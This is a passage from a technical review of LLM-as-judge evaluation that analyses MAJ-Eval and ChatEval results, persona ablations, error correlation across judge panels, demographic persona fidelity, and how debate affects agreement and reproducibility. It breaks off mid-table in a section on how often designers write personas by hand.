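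The second test used summaries that combine the findings of several medical studies. The human ratings come from *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023), which found that automated metrics and human ratings produce different rankings of summarisation systems. MAJ-Eval's developers randomly sampled 17 summaries from each of six systems, 102 in all. "PIO consistency" means a summary matches the reference on population, intervention and outcome. Effect direction is the reported impact of the treatment, and evidence strength is how well the studies support the claim.

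| Evaluator | Overall | Fluency | PIO consistency | Effect direction | Evidence strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| G-Eval, Qwen3-235B | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| G-Eval, Claude | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| ChatEval, GPT-4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
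| ChatEval, Qwen3-235B | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| ChatEval, Claude | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| MAJ-Eval, Qwen3-235B | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| MAJ-Eval, Claude | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Here MAJ-Eval's overall lead over the best baseline is only 0.05. Each version of MAJ-Eval beats every baseline on three of the eight dimensions across the two tasks, although the developers write that it outperformed all baselines on most dimensions. Among evaluators that share a base model, MAJ-Eval leads on six of the eight dimensions with Claude and five with Qwen.

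On PIO consistency, MAJ-Eval did worse than both BERTScore and G-Eval. The developers suggest that similarity metrics are better at matching a summary to a reference. This accounts for BERTScore's result, but it can't be the whole explanation, because G-Eval did best of all and is an LLM judge.

Medical researchers were the best group on evidence strength with Qwen but not with Claude, although the developers also claim they were best with both base models. With Claude, the medical researchers' correlation was 0.23, the joint lowest of the six groups, and the experts on systematic reviews had the highest, at 0.26.

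One worked example concerns oxygen therapy for a chronic lung disease. The reference summary allows no firm conclusion about whether the treatment works, while the generated summary mentions some evidence that it may improve exercise performance. Human raters gave the generated summary 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. MAJ-Eval's medical-researcher personas gave it 3 out of 5, which also converts to 0.50. They objected to missing terminology, clumsy repetition, and the failure to separate patients whose blood oxygen drops from patients whose blood oxygen does not. The published summary of their evaluation does not list the claim of a possible benefit as a fault.

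In the same example, the paper converts G-Eval's score of 3.08 to 1.00, which makes G-Eval look badly wrong. This appears to be a mistake. G-Eval's prompt also uses a scale from 1 to 5, and the conversion applied to the other two evaluators would give (3.08 − 1) / 4 = 0.52, which is almost as close to the human score as MAJ-Eval's score.

Both samples are small, and the approximate 95% interval for MAJ-Eval's overall correlation with Claude runs from 0.26 to 0.64 on the stories and from 0.21 to 0.55 on the medical summaries. A paired test against G-Eval would be more precise, but Williams's test, which is the paired test for correlations, also requires the correlation between the two evaluators' scores, which the paper does not report. MAJ-Eval's lead of 0.16 over G-Eval on stories would be statistically significant if their scores correlated at about 0.73 or more. Its lead of 0.05 on medical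 summaries would not be significant even at a correlation of 0.9 (p ≈ 0.23).

### ChatEval on two unfamiliar tasks

ChatEval's results directly test whether fixed personas carry over to new tasks, because the same two personas, General Public and Critic, judged both the storybook questions and the medical summaries. With GPT-4, ChatEval scored higher than G-Eval on the storybook questions (0.36 versus 0.28) but lower on the medical summaries (0.20 versus 0.34). MAJ-Eval's developers conclude that such methods depend on hand-written prompts and do not transfer easily.

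The pattern reversed when Qwen was the base model. ChatEval lost to the single judge on stories (0.21 to 0.26) and won on medical summaries (0.34 to 0.20). With Claude, it lost on both. In all, ChatEval beat the single judge in two of six comparisons, once on stories and once on medical summaries. These results are evidence that the panel's advantage is unreliable, but they do not show that its personas suit stories and fail in medicine.

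The test also put ChatEval at a disadvantage. Chan and colleagues designed its prompt to compare two answers, but MAJ-Eval's developers used it to score one text and left the space for the second answer empty. In both published examples, the agents remark that the second assistant provided nothing and give it the lowest score. On the hay question, the Critic repeats the General Public's message word for word. ChatEval might have done better with a prompt rewritten to score single texts, and the developers could have tried this, since they adapted other parts of the prompt.

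Even so, the agents' comments in these examples fit the complaint about generic personas. Both agents praise the oxygen summary as clear and concise. The Critic also says briefly that it could be more specific about further studies, but neither agent discusses whether the treatment works.

### What the detailed personas add

The developers tested their personas by replacing each one with a single line, such as "You are a preschool teacher who often reads books to your students." The table compares the overall correlations with those of G-Eval or ChatEval, whichever did better on the same base model.

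| Task and base model | Best baseline | MAJ-Eval, one-line roles | MAJ-Eval, detailed personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Qwen3-235B | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Medical, Qwen3-235B | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Medical, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

(The main results give 0.39 for the last figure.)

On stories, MAJ-Eval got most of its improvement over the baselines from one-line roles. The detailed personas added 0.01 with Qwen and 0.04 with Claude. On medical summaries, they added 0.15 with Qwen and 0.10 with Claude, and without them MAJ-Eval would have scored below the best baseline. The task description for stories already includes what parents want from a question, but the medical one has little about what makes a summary trustworthy, which may be why the personas helped more there.

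The experiment does not test whether the personas need to come from research, because the one-line roles keep the stakeholder groups that the model found in the papers and remove only the detail. A more useful control would have the model write equally long personas without reading any papers. If those performed as well, the benefit would come from longer and more varied prompts rather than from the research.

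Averaging probably also contributes to MAJ-Eval's advantage. On medical summaries with Qwen, the four groups had an average correlation of 0.28 individually, while their combined score reached 0.39. With Claude, the gain was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.39. Combining scores reduces the effect of individual errors and produces fewer ties than a single judge that mostly gives whole numbers. No baseline in the study had as many scores to average, and the developers did not try sampling a single judge repeatedly.

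*Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* used a simpler method, taking the median score of three judge models from different providers for each of 80 summaries. The median scores had a correlation of 0.87 with expert ratings, compared with 0.82 between a typical expert and the others. This is far above MAJ-Eval's 0.39, but the summaries came from methods ranging from word counting to language models, so differences in quality were probably much easier to see. The panel also distinguished poorly between dimensions, as its scores for one dimension correlated almost as well with the experts' scores for other dimensions (0.85) as with those for the same one (0.87).

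### Debate and agreement within groups

The developers compared each group's scores before and after its debate. Across both tasks and both base models, 15 of the 20 groups moved closer to the human ratings. If debate made no difference and the groups were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But the groups share texts and base models, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

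The language-researcher personas run on Qwen were among those whose correlation with human ratings fell. According to the developers, these personas first scored by the task description, then began to discuss vocabulary richness and how a question helps a child draw inferences. The developers argue that these ideas enrich the evaluation beyond what the human raters considered. They may be right, but if a rise in correlation counts as better judgment, treating a fall as broader judgment makes the test hard to fail. Checking their claim would require new human ratings of those extra qualities.

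Debate affected agreement within the groups in opposite ways. The table averages Krippendorff's alpha over the groups on each panel.

| Task and base model | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, Qwen3-235B | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Medical, Qwen3-235B | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Medical, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Agreement rose in all 11 of Claude's groups. It fell in eight of Qwen's nine and stayed the same in the other. The prompts may have encouraged both agreement and disagreement, since they include instructions to reflect on other agents' views but not to "duplicate or closely mirror" their evaluations. Perhaps Qwen followed the second instruction more closely. Most groups still moved closer to the human ratings, so greater agreement among agents can't be the only way debate helped.

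### Cost

Creating personas takes about 34,100 tokens per paper, and a debate takes about 18,300 tokens for each group and each text evaluated. The developers calculate a total of 141,329 tokens for one text with two papers and four groups, which costs $0.42 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at $3 per million tokens. One evaluation takes 34 seconds with Claude and 26 seconds with Qwen.

The personas need writing only once, so each further text costs less to evaluate, about $0.22 with four groups. This estimate uses a single price for all tokens, although providers usually charge more for the tokens a model generates. Scoring all 600 rated medical summaries with six groups would have cost about $200 by the developers' own figures, and could have greatly reduced the uncertainty in their medical results.

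### How general is the method?

A month after the first version of MAJ-Eval appeared, Yu credited it with avoiding the need to hand-craft roles for each new task. Its developers similarly claim that their results show it generalises across domains. The same procedure worked on two quite different tasks, and with two base models, without anyone writing a persona. No other panel described so far has been tested comparably.

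People still chose which papers to use. The developers searched for qualitative studies through the papers that introduced each dataset and through keywords on Google Scholar. They picked three papers for stories and two for medicine, based on recency, relevance and available resources. A different selection could have produced different stakeholders, but the developers did not try one.

The selected papers were also closely connected to the test data. All three papers on story reading share authors with MAJ-Eval, and so does the StorySparkQA dataset. In medicine, one of the two source papers shares an author with the study that supplied the human ratings. This overlap is not improper, but it means that people who decided what the raters should look for also helped write the papers the personas came from. A team in a new field may not find literature that fits its evaluation so well.

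The remaining choices depend on the base model. From the same three papers, Claude produced teachers and educational experts, while Qwen produced early childhood educators and language researchers. From the two medical papers, Claude produced six groups and Qwen four. Two teams that follow the procedure exactly can therefore get different panels, which is the problem MAJ-Eval was built to solve. Sampling adds variation too, because the developers ran Qwen at a temperature of 0.6 and Claude at 1.0. They report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the scores would change with new personas. Another team could avoid this variation by reusing the original personas, but the paper includes only nine of them.

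Automatic extraction can also turn an opinion into an evaluation dimension. One persona for the medical task, a retired reviewer named Thomas Kessler, worries that language models will devalue rigorous methods in systematic reviews. This view about technology gives the agent no standard for scoring a summary of oxygen trials. A person writing personas by hand would probably have left it out.

The developers concede that they tested only two domains, which have limited human ratings and are a small part of real applications, and that few datasets contain ratings from several kinds of stakeholder. The lack of stakeholder ratings is a serious gap because experts supplied the ratings in both tests. The results show how well simulated parents and children agree with experts, but they don't show whether the simulations resemble real parents and children. The developers also did not test smaller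 models, on the grounds that the baselines used large ones too.

Success on one medical task may not carry over to other medical tasks. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* tested six open models on several kinds of clinical text, using configurations that included a multi-agent setup. Agreement with experts varied substantially by task, criterion and prompt.

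MAJ-Eval's clearest advantage for reproducibility is that a list of source papers is easier to report and criticise than a designer's intuition. Two teams could test whether the method also makes scores more reproducible by independently choosing papers for the same task, building their panels, and comparing the results.

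## Whether role-playing judges differ in their judgments

Persona panels such as ChatEval and MAJ-Eval assume that agents with different personas judge differently. This can mean the agents give different reasons or scores, make different mistakes, or differ in the same way as the people they represent. A panel can have any one of these differences without the others. Recent studies suggest that personas change the reasons more than the scores, and that judges' errors overlap heavily even when they run on different models.

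### Four kinds of diversity

In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (Jung and Na, 2026), 32 agents with detailed personas chat with an AI assistant and rate its replies from 0 to 1. Two of them received the same generic guide to fixing an account problem. One, playing a chief technology officer, gave it 0.4 because it did not address the error code that agent had mentioned. The other, playing a student, gave it 0.8 and found the steps easy to follow, but wanted an explanation of the cause.

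The reasons and the scores both differ here. The example can't show whether the two agents would go wrong on different replies, or whether real technology executives and students would react this way. Those questions need other data:

| Kind of diversity | How to measure it | What ChatEval and MAJ-Eval report |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and reasons | Compare the texts, or count distinct issues after merging duplicates | Selected transcripts, in some of which one agent copies another |
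| Scores before discussion | Compare personas with each other and with the same model without a persona | MAJ-Eval gives agreement within groups; ChatEval gives no figures |
| Independent errors | Mark each judgment right or wrong against human labels, then correlate the marks | No figures |
| Faithful representation | Compare simulated ratings with those of real members of the group | No figures |

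The imperfect agreement within MAJ-Eval's groups before debate shows that their agents gave different scores, but part of the difference may be chance, because the developers ran both models with some randomness. ChatEval's test with identical roles measured accuracy, which diversity is meant to improve, but not how much the judgments differed.

Different scores are weak evidence of different errors, because a strict judge and a lenient one can disagree on every score and still make the same ranking mistakes.

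### How many judges a panel is worth

Statisticians have a standard formula for how much correlated opinions add. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation r. The average of N judges then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

An average of M independent judges would have a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of judges:

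N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With five judges and r = 0.6, the effective number of judges is 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.67 here. The formula describes how much random error averaging removes, but it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how accurate each judge is.

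A bias that all the judges share does not average out at all. If every judge scores b points too high on average, so does the panel, and its root-mean-square error is

RMSE = √(b² + σ² / N_eff)

If the judges share a constant bias of b = 0.4 and their remaining errors have a standard deviation of σ = 0.6, one judge has an error of 0.72, and five judges with r = 0.6 have an error of 0.64. Five independent judges would have an error of 0.48, and adding more judges could not bring it below 0.40. The bias also leaves r unchanged, so a panel can have a high effective number of judges and still score every text too generously, which only comparison with human scores can reveal.

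### Measured correlations

Most measurements of r come from tasks with a definite right answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how two sentences are logically related, and used the majority label of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several panels choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a panel that checks labels for products sold online.

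| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
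| Six frontier and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The rows from Hossain and colleagues use the same 400 pairs of answers, so they are directly comparable. The three strongest models come from three different companies, yet together they are equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their individual accuracy averages 92%, and their few errors tend to fall on the same pairs. Wrong reference labels may contribute to this overlap, because when several judges correctly contradict a wrong label, they are counted as sharing an error.

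A panel with a higher effective number isn't always more accurate. The mixed panel of eleven has the highest effective number in the table, but its majority vote was right in 91.5% of cases, against 93.3% for the three strong models. On a second dataset, about safety, the strong models had less of an advantage and the mixed panel was right more often (71.3% against 68.0%). In Kohli's study, the best single judge roughly tied with the panel on one dataset (71.8% against 72.0%) and beat it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. That comparison slightly favors the single judge, because identifying the best one requires knowing the right answers.

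*SynthAVE* has the clearest comparison of how much a persona panel loses by running on one base model. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. A panel of five would be worth 1.6 independent judges if they came from the same family and 2.1 if they came from different families. *SynthAVE* concludes that a new prompt adds little compared with a new model family.

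Other results are less clear. Kohli found correlations of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, but the panel had only two same-family pairs, and its three most correlated pairs were all of models from different companies. In the panel of small open models, a same-family pair is one model with two different prompts. Compared with pairs of different models, these pairs had less similar errors on one dataset (by 0.08) and more similar errors on another (by 0.19). So changing the prompt can sometimes make two judges' errors differ as much as changing the model does. This may be partly because one prompt makes a judge less accurate, since the judges that used the simpler prompt were more accurate than the whole panel.

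*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) collected 16 votes at a time from one model with one prompt on which version of a web page or product would win a live test. The votes correlated at 0.34 to 0.51, which made 16 votes equivalent to only 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones. Drawing half the votes from a second model or a second prompt made no clear difference. However, judges also agree when they are right, so these correlations don't measure shared errors alone. The same caveat applies to *RoPoLL* (2026), which reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the scores of 13 judges.

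Neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues measured the errors of judges that differ only in persona. Kohli mentions that persona prompts could change the pattern. In that study, rewording the prompt hardly affected the correlation, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. But each change applied to all nine judges at once, whereas a persona panel gives each judge a different prompt.

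### Do personas change the scores?

The evidence on scores given before discussion is more direct, and it suggests most personas have little effect. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) gave personas to models that judge whether search results are relevant. For most models, the judgments stayed close to those of a judge without a persona. Some roles brought certain models slightly closer to human judgments on one collection of searches, but the gains were weaker and less consistent on another.

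Jung and Na's experiment is much larger, with 960 conversations. Their 32 personas combine a profession, an age, a region and a level of expertise with a profile on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. Each agent also keeps a diary and has a simulated emotional state, so it can run out of patience. Each agent did 15 tasks with each of two pairs of models, and the agents never talked to each other.

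Differences between judges explained only 0.3% of the variation in scores with one pair of models and 1.0% with the other, while differences between tasks explained 24% to 29%. The rest, more than 70%, combines chance with any tendency of particular personas to react differently to particular tasks. Chance seems to be the larger part. When all 32 agents repeated one task, their scores in the two runs were practically uncorrelated (0.003), so on that task, at least, a persona's score did not reflect a stable opinion.

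Averaging the agents' scores still made the panel reliable. Jung and Na estimate reliability with an intraclass correlation, which indicates how closely a panel's average scores would match those of another panel of the same kind. The correlation was 0.29 for one agent, 0.77 for eight and 0.93 for 32. For a control group of 32 agents with no personas, it was 0.30, 0.75 and 0.93 at the same panel sizes, so the personas were not needed for reliable scores.

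In a smaller test on three tasks, detailed personas made the agents' scores more alike. The standard deviation among eight agents was 0.087 with detailed personas, 0.160 with simple ones and 0.164 with none. Jung and Na present this as an advantage because consistent scores are easier to use, but it is surprising if the personas are meant to widen the range of opinion.

These differences are much smaller than the gap between Song and colleagues' strict and lenient judges. Those judges' prompts specified how high to score, while a profession or personality only implies it. A role seems to move scores reliably when it includes an instruction about scoring.

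### Simulated groups and real ones

A persona might still be worthwhile if it made the judge rate as a particular group of people would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models and 43,402 ratings by 971 people. The people had rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets or the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales. The models rated the same texts with and without a profile stating one or two of the rater's traits (gender, age, race and education).

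Averages can hide differences between groups, so the study compares whole distributions. Let Pₖ be the share of the model's probability on the first k points of the scale, and Qₖ the share of the group's ratings there. The similarity is

s = 1 − (1/4) Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, summed over k = 1 to 4

It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 when they sit at opposite ends of the scale. The paper's example is a coarse, angry comment about laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, and the model is Llama 70B:

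| | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Model, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |
| Model, "man" profile | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Model, "woman" profile | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The men and women gave the comment the same average rating, 2.5, but only the women were divided. The "man" profile raised the model's similarity to the men from 0.76 to 0.91. The "woman" profile raised its similarity to the women only from 0.64 to 0.67, because the model became almost certain that the comment was harmless, while one of the four women found it very offensive.

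Across all the data, models without a profile came closest to White and college-educated raters. On average across groups, adding a profile had little effect on models trained to follow instructions, because the profiles moved the models towards majority groups and away from minority groups. The harm was greatest for judgments of offensiveness, and profiles that combined two attributes made it worse. A designer who adds a persona from a minority group to represent that group may therefore make the panel's judgments less like the group's own.

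The result applies to short demographic profiles and to models of up to 70 billion parameters. MAJ-Eval's personas also describe a person's work and concerns, which may help, but more description doesn't necessarily produce more varied views. In *More Is Not More* (2026), annotators compared answers from models given only a role with answers from models also given basic demographic details. They found a broader range of viewpoints in the role-only answer in 38% of judgments and in the answer with added demographics in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

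### Mixed models, with and without debate

Personas on one model produce limited variety, so a designer might prefer to mix base models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested both approaches by measuring how consistently the evaluator judges pairs of answers when their order changes. Panels of three different models, which voted without discussion, gave 2% to 13% fewer inconsistent verdicts than their best member. ChatEval with three personas on one model was usually less consistent than that model alone. With Qwen3-4B, the share of inconsistent verdicts rose from 13% to 33% on easy pairs and from 39% to 65% on hard ones. Replacing the Psychologist persona with the General Public didn't solve the problem, nor did limiting the debate to one round or having the personas speak simultaneously.

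The one exception was Qwen3-30B on hard pairs, where ChatEval lowered the rate from 65% to 52%. This drop is doubtful, because the paper's main results report a rate of 41% for the same model judging the hard set alone. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the successful panels mixed models and did not debate, while ChatEval used a single model with debate.

*PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) evaluates how well a model plays an assigned character, using several different models as judges and a form of debate. The judges themselves have no personas. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.2 score each performance separately on eight dimensions. If they disagree strongly, each submits a written case to a referee, GPT-4o mini, which sets the score. Otherwise the system averages their scores.

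The panel's overall correlation with human ratings was 0.683, against 0.669 for Qwen3-32B alone. The paper describes the panel as consistently closer to human judgment on all eight dimensions, but its table shows the single judge ahead on four of them, including behavioral coherence (0.542 against 0.419). The average over the eight dimensions is 0.598 for the panel and 0.591 for the single judge. Because this lead is so small and the paper reports no version of the panel without the referee, the result provides almost no evidence about the value of debate. The panel's overall correlation was no lower than the single judge's, however, even though the panel included two weaker judges with correlations of 0.484 and 0.330.

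A study of Persian literary texts isolates the discussion better. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude rate 200 short texts, half of them written by people and half by GPT-3.5. They combined the three models' ratings by majority vote, and separately let the models comment on one another's scores and revise their own. Five people had rated the same texts. The table shows Spearman correlations with their average:

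| | Originality | Fluency | Elaboration | Emotion | Creativity | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Debate | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

Debate was ahead on five dimensions, but by at most 0.06, which is within the uncertainty expected with 200 texts. Modarres and colleagues call the differences negligible, and neither method consistently beat the best single model. Both methods did poorly on attractiveness, where the correlations were not statistically significant. Debate cannot improve these judgments if all three models fail to recognise what people find attractive.

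### What discussion does to disagreement

Even if roles or different models create some initial variety, discussion may remove it. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, followed seven judges from seven providers through three rounds of debate about whether computer programs were correct. Each judge saw the others' verdicts and short extracts from their reasoning, without names. For the 291 programs with usable answers in every round, the results were:

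| | Before debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous panels | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Individual verdicts that changed | – | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The judges came to agree almost completely, but their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. When a judge changed its verdict, it joined the majority in 96.3% of cases.

Persuasion accounts for little of the rise in unanimity. When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts, the rise was 79.6% as large as in the full debate. When the judges saw the other verdicts without the reasons, it was 91.5% as large. The full debate raised unanimity by only another 4.3 percentage points. Much of the apparent convergence through argument may therefore come from answering a second time. Fadel and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, separate the two effects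 similarly, by running the same agents alone for the same number of rounds.

The disagreement that disappeared during the debate had been useful for finding errors. In the blind vote on all 600 programs before the debate, the panel was right in 65.3% of the cases where it split four to three and in 85.5% of the others, so a user could have sent the split cases to a person for checking. By the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous, and checking split votes would have caught none of them. The 291 programs were easier than average because judges more often gave unusable answers on disputed ones, so the exact figures may not hold for harder cases.

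Shu's judges had no personas, and a strong role might help an agent hold its position. But Song and colleagues' strict and lenient judges finished close together, and only some of MADISSE's debaters kept their assigned side. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers further evidence from a different task. Five agents on one model debate how to write a story, an essay or a research idea. The researchers ran each debate 15 times and estimated how many distinct texts resulted, from 1 (all the same) to 15.

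Debate between identical agents produced less varied texts than a single agent did in all eight combinations of model and task. Giving the agents different professional personas raised the estimate of variety in all eight, but only by about 0.11 on average. A further change gave each agent a way of thinking, such as analytical or emotional, repeated that instruction in every round, and showed the agent only the two answers least like its own. This raised the estimate by another 0.38. For an evaluator, though, variety is useful only if it helps tell good texts from bad ones, and no one has tested this method on judging.

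### Finding more problems

The best argument for personas is that a score is only part of an evaluation. A developer who wants to improve a chatbot needs to know what is wrong with it, and two judges who both give it 0.8 may have noticed different faults. If so, a persona can be useful even if it doesn't change the score.

Jung and Na's results support separating the two purposes. They merged similar observations from the agents' diaries and found that the number of distinct issues grew roughly as

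issues = 7.8 × N^0.69

for a panel of N agents. Doubling the panel therefore produced about 60% more issues. With eight agents, the reliability of the scores had already reached 82% of its value for 32 agents, but the panel had found only 42% of the issues. Agents with expert personas covered 114 categories of issue, against 60 for novices, although their average scores were close (0.81 and 0.84). One expert reported a timeout error with technical details in its first message, which demanded a precise diagnosis. A novice described the same fault vaguely, and generic advice was enough to satisfy it.

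The control without personas again limits the conclusion, because the number of issues grew almost as fast there, with an exponent of 0.67. Long conversations that vary by chance uncover new problems even without personas. Personas instead changed the number of observations in each conversation, which in the three-task test was 13.2 with detailed personas, 9.0 with simple ones and 8.6 with none. Simple personas, which are closer to what most debate panels use, added almost nothing.

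Running the same agent eight times gave 12.8 observations per conversation, nearly as many as eight different personas. The detailed setup may therefore matter more than the variety of personas. But this count doesn't show how often the eight copies repeated each other, and variety should help most by reducing repetition. Jung and Na also did not check whether the reported issues were real faults. When people who had tried the same chatbot read the agents' diaries, 41% said the agents had found issues they had missed, and 19% said the reverse.

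The experts found more partly because they asked harder questions, which a judge reading a finished summary can't do. Several such judges can still look for different faults. A panel can benefit from this without debating or agreeing on a score, by collecting each agent's objections separately and having a person, or a model with access to the source, check them.

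## Why hand-written roles are hard to reproduce and transfer

A written role that improves an evaluation helps other teams only if they can get the same improvement. That can mean repeating a run, reproducing a finding or transferring the evaluator, and personas affect each differently.

Repeating a run means sending the same prompts and texts to the same model and checking whether the scores are the same. Reproducing a finding means rebuilding the evaluator from its published description, perhaps with another model, and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Transferring an evaluator means using it on a new task, such as judging medical summaries instead of news summaries, and checking whether it agrees with human raters there too.

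A finding is hard to reproduce if the paper gives only a label for a persona, such as "critic", because many different instructions fit that label. If the full text is available, the persona doesn't prevent others from repeating the run, but the same text may be wrong for a new task.

### What a published description leaves out

ChatEval is better documented than many systems. Chan and colleagues printed all five personas, released their code, and set the temperature to 0 to make their results reproducible. But they identified the models only as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, without dated versions. OpenAI has updated the models behind those names, so a team that has every prompt may still be unable to repeat the original run. Laddha and colleagues list silent model updates like these among the drawbacks of proprietary judges.

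The August 2023 paper also sets the default panel at two agents but doesn't specify which two of the five personas they have. There are ten possible pairs, or twenty when agents speak one by one, because the order then matters. The example in the released code uses the General Public and the Critic, and later teams have taken these as the default.

Laddha and colleagues had panels of three small models debate whether answers to questions were correct, and no panel beat its strongest member working alone. The best panel, three copies of Qwen3-4B at different temperatures, reached 87.0%, against 87.8% for the single model. This result differs from ChatEval's gains from debate, but it doesn't directly test whether those gains reproduce, because the agents had no personas, followed a different procedure, and gave right-or-wrong verdicts instead of judging quality.

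### One label, two critics

Ma and colleagues write that they adopt ChatEval's pairing of General Public and Critic in their study of bias. Their Critic has the same name as the original but quite different instructions:

| | ChatEval | *Judging with Many Minds* |
|---|---|---|
| What the Critic examines | Fluency, clarity and wording, as well as the other agents' judgments | The other agents' evaluations, for weaknesses, biases and gaps |
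| When it has to object | It questions the others' judgments, and offers an alternative if the answers are level | Always, with one point about the reasoning and one about the scores |
| Effect on the result | Its scores count as much as any other agent's | Its scores do not count |

Ma and colleagues changed the wording because smaller models criticized consistently only when the prompt was firmer. The same persona can therefore produce different behavior on different base models. A team using the persona on a new model can keep the original words and accept that the agent may act differently, or change the words to get the intended behavior. Either way, a difference in results is hard to interpret.

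Their description of ChatEval also differs from the original. They say that General Public agents deliver the final verdicts while "referee" agents act as critics or experts, but in ChatEval every agent is a referee and every agent's judgment counts. They also explain why they left out the "Analyst or Supporter" agents they attribute to ChatEval, but none of the five personas in the August 2023 paper has either name. Someone who rebuilt ChatEval from this description would build a different system.

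This doesn't invalidate their findings on bias, but those findings apply to a panel with a more demanding Critic than ChatEval's. Tests of DEBATE showed that the wording of a critic's prompt can matter a great deal.

*Multi-Agent-as-Judge* describes two hypothetical "teacher" agents, one that checks grammar and one that values engagement. Both are reasonable interpretations of what a teacher cares about, but they could judge the same text differently. For example, MAJ-Eval's tests include the storybook question "what do you use to cut hay? a mower." The first teacher would probably mark it down for missing capital letters. The second might like its simplicity, or complain that it doesn't invite conversation.

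If a paper reports that adding a teacher persona improved agreement with human raters, another team may fail to reproduce the result only because its teacher prompt describes different criteria. Which version agrees better with the raters also depends on what the researchers asked them to score.

### Leftover instructions in new tasks

ChatEval adapted its General Public persona from work on news summaries, and the persona is still "looking for updates on the investigation" when it judges answers to general questions. MAJ-Eval kept the original personas when testing ChatEval, so the same persona also judged questions for small children and summaries of medical research.

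No one has tested whether the phrase does any harm. It may have no effect on the models' output, and ChatEval did better than its single judge with the phrase in place. Rerunning the benchmark without it would be an easy way to find out.

Task instructions can also keep wording from an earlier task. The ChatEval prompt that *Multi-Agent-as-Judge* prints for both of its tasks has slots for the source and the text to be judged, but its fixed wording refers to the usefulness of "the QA pairs". If the experiments used the prompt as printed, the agents judging medical summaries were told to assess question-answer pairs. This may have contributed to ChatEval's uneven results on the two tasks.

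Evaluation dimensions, like personas, are hard to transfer between tasks. "Clinical consistency" does not apply to a children's story, for which the MAJ-Eval paper suggests "child engagement" instead. The paper also says that factual consistency may not carry over from summaries to dialogue. For a summary, it usually means agreement with the source article. A reply in a conversation may have no source, so the designer has to decide whether the reply should agree with a supplied fact, the speaker's earlier remarks, or facts about the world in general.

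A mismatch of this kind may not cause a visible failure, because a model asked for a score will usually give one. In MAJ-Eval's tests, ChatEval's agents scored the missing second text, and on the medical task they gave it 0 on a scale that started at 1. Scores on a meaningless dimension would probably look ordinary. Comparing the scores with human ratings could expose the problem, but teams often use an LLM judge because they have few such ratings.

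### How often designers write personas by hand

The July 2026 survey by Motger and colleagues covers 141 studies of multi-agent debate published between 2023 and 2025. Some studies propose several systems, so the survey classifies 151 approaches:

| How the approach assigns personas | Approaches | Share |
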